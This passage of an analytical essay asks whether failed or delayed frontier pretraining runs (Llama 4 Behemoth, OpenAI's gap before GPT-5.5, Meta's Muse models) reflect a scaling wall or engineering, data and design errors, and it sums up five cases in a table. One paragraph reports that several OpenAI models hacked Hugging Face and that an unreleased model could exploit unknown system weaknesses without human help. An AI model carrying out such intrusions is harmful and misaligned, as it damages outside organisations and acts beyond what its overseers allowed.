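One was chunked attention, which reduces computation on long texts by dividing them into blocks and letting each token use only the earlier tokens in its own block. With 64,000 tokens in blocks of 8,000, this takes an eighth of the computation of ordinary attention. But token 8,001 starts a new block, so in the chunked layers it cannot use any earlier token. Some of Behemoth's layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues argue that they were not enough for a model that had to reason over many thousands of tokens. They also believe Meta lacked the tests to notice the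 problem in time.

Another was the way the model assigned tokens to experts. Most mixture-of-experts models pick the K best experts for each token, which can overload popular experts and leave others idle. Behemoth at first used the reverse method, in which each expert picks the tokens that suit it best. With T tokens and E experts, each expert takes

N = K × T / E

tokens. If a batch has 128,000 tokens, there are 16 experts and K is 1, every expert takes exactly 8,000. This keeps all the chips equally busy, but several experts can pick the same token while no expert picks another. The method also works badly when the model writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time and the experts have few tokens to choose from.

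Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run. Patel and colleagues say that the finished model was meaningfully worse than one trained with the usual method from the start. A main attraction of the original method is that it makes better use of many chips, so Meta's choice shows how a big cluster can harm a model without breaking down.

Meta also switched its data during the run, from public collections of web pages to pages it had crawled itself. The team struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates. Microsoft AI found that repeated text can make larger models scale worse, so duplicates alone could have looked like a partial wall. The team also adopted some design choices without testing them properly at small scale, which would have made any forecast of the model's loss less reliable.

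Hardware faults probably weren't Behemoth's main problem. Lockwood's *Llama 4* says that Meta trained Behemoth, which had two trillion parameters with 288 billion active for each token, on 32,000 GPUs with more than 30 trillion tokens. Salpekar and colleagues recorded the failures of a job that also used about 32,000 GPUs to train a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters, so that job may well have been Behemoth.

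The amount of computing is also similar. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to at least 5.2 × 10^25 operations for Behemoth. At an MFU of 40%, that would take about 36 million GPU-hours on H100s, compared with roughly 57 million for the recorded job.

If the two are the same, interruptions can't explain the result. The job lost at most 5% of its time, and losing that much would raise the removable loss by less than 1%. Silent data corruption is harder to rule out, though Meta traced the cases it found to a few servers.

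Meta's experience with 100,000 GPUs therefore has little bearing on Behemoth. Li and colleagues say that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs for Llama 4, but they may mean other models in the family or later training. The full-scale test of FT-HSDP used a dense model and was too short to train it fully.

Design and data errors are the best explanation for Behemoth's reported weakness (moderate confidence). Several of these errors would explain it well, but SemiAnalysis describes them as its beliefs. Meta has not published a comparison of small models trained with and without each design or data choice, which would settle the matter.

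### OpenAI's missing pretraining run

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful, full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI had completed and released GPT-4.5 in that period, but it counts as an exception only if it was successful, widely deployed and a frontier model. The sentence OpenAI deleted would support excluding it.

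An 18-month gap could easily suggest a wall, and Bell's podcast presents OpenAI's repeated attempts that way. SemiAnalysis instead presented the gap as a technical hurdle that Google had overcome with its TPUs. But Google and OpenAI also differ in their data, software and methods, so this comparison can't show that the chips made the difference.

Other reports pointed to problems that OpenAI could fix. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was working on a model code-named Shallotpeat, and a person familiar with the model said it was meant to fix bugs from pretraining. "Bugs" could mean anything from faulty code to bad data.

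Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was more open about the company's effort to improve pretraining than about what prompted it. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview published on December 1, he said that OpenAI had spent half a year "supercharging" its pretraining and had internal models as good as Gemini 3. He also stressed the engineering, saying that OpenAI could not use as many GPUs as it does without fast code and reliable arithmetic.

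OpenAI recovered within months. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 on April 23, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Spud "a new base, a new pre-train". In The Transcript Desk's *GPT 5.5 vs Claude 4.7*, a SemiAnalysis host said the model put OpenAI back on the frontier.

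This makes it unlikely, with moderate confidence, that a wall caused the gap. It is much less clear whether OpenAI had repaired broken engineering or found better methods. Brockman credited about two years of research. In a clip that Latent.Space posted in June 2026, Chen similarly said that OpenAI had always found "better engineering or some new research insight" to get past a boundary. If each boundary needs a new idea, only adding compute to the old methods might have given disappointing results.

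### Runs that went well, and some disappointments in 2026

Muse Wonder is the best-documented success among recent giant runs. Meta trained it on some or all of Prometheus, with pretraining goodput above 85%. Lee and colleagues call its performance on agentic tasks state of the art.

Six months earlier, Meta had looked much weaker. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Muse Spark model trailed two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks when it came out in April 2026, and attributes the setback to Meta's decision to rebuild its AI team from the ground up. Someone who knew only Muse Spark's results and Meta's enormous spending might have read them as signs of a wall, but Muse Wonder soon provided strong evidence against one.

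Kan and colleagues were also unimpressed by Google's mid-2026 models and judged Gemini 3.5 Pro worse at coding than Anthropic's Opus. Their opinion of the product is not evidence that a training run failed or that its loss was above the curve.

Gemini 3, GPT-5.5 and Muse Wonder make it hard to argue that giant pretraining runs stopped being worthwhile in 2024. They are weaker evidence about the scaling law, because Google, OpenAI and Meta have not published predicted and actual losses for them. More compute, better data and better methods probably all contributed to their success. The models do show that large clusters can be reliable enough to produce a leading model.

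### Delays that are neither a wall nor a fault

A model can also be late because its developer considers it dangerous. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In July, several of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without human help.

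In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because the model was too capable, which is nearly the opposite of a wall. Without OpenAI's announcement, an outsider would have seen only that no new model had appeared. Marcus's argument from the absence of GPT-5 has this weakness, since a model can be missing for many reasons.

Companies also hold models back for commercial reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it said it might stop offering the model to developers because it was so expensive to run. In late 2024, Altman said that OpenAI's models had become too complex for the company to release as many things at once as it wanted, and that it faced hard choices about computing power. The Decoder reports that in 2026 OpenAI shut down its video app Sora partly to free up capacity for Spud.

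A lab may have the chips for a giant run but use them for something else. Kan and colleagues call reinforcement learning the most important way to improve AI today, so a developer could reasonably use its next tenfold increase in compute for that. They also say that SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI, sells $26 billion a year of GPU capacity to Anthropic and Google. xAI can't use that capacity to train its own models.

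### How often have people confused the two?

The table lists a verdict for each of the five disputed cases. Muse Spark is not among them because its published critics blamed Meta's reorganization rather than scaling.

| Case | Did people call it a wall? | Most likely explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | Yes, widely | Normal diminishing returns and a high price, with some shortage of data | Moderate |
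| Gemini, late 2024 | Yes, as part of a pattern | Unknown, but a lasting wall is unlikely | Low |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Yes, as part of a pattern | Unknown, but possibly poor value for its cost | Low |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Less often | Errors in design and data | Moderate |
| OpenAI's pretraining in 2025 | Sometimes | A problem that OpenAI could fix, in engineering or research | Moderate |

None of the five cases is a confirmed wall, or a proven hardware failure that people mistook for one. Two were probably failures of design, engineering or research, one showed normal returns, and two remain unexplained. The clearest documented bug that could have been mistaken for a wall was in SmolLM3, a much smaller run.

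Claims that AI had hit a wall were loudest in late 2024, but the evidence suggests that the models behind those claims had more trouble with cost and data than with hardware failures. The most common mistake seems to have been treating a model that was poor value for money as one that performed worse than its scaling curve predicted. Engineering problems added to the confusion mainly by delaying models.

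These counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because labs don't announce every giant run and nobody outside them knows how many there have been. Two failures would be 20% of the runs between 2024 and 2026 if there were 10, but 5% if there were 40. The known cases are also a biased sample, because reporters hear about a famous model's delay far more often than about a run that was quietly abandoned or finished on time. The lack of a 2026 case from xAI or Anthropic in the table is no evidence that their runs went smoothly.

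The five cases are also not independent. A single Bloomberg report is the main source for three of them, and including the claim about OpenAI's missing run counts GPT-4.5 as a failure twice. Anyone who treated the cases as five separate tests of scaling would be far too confident in the result.
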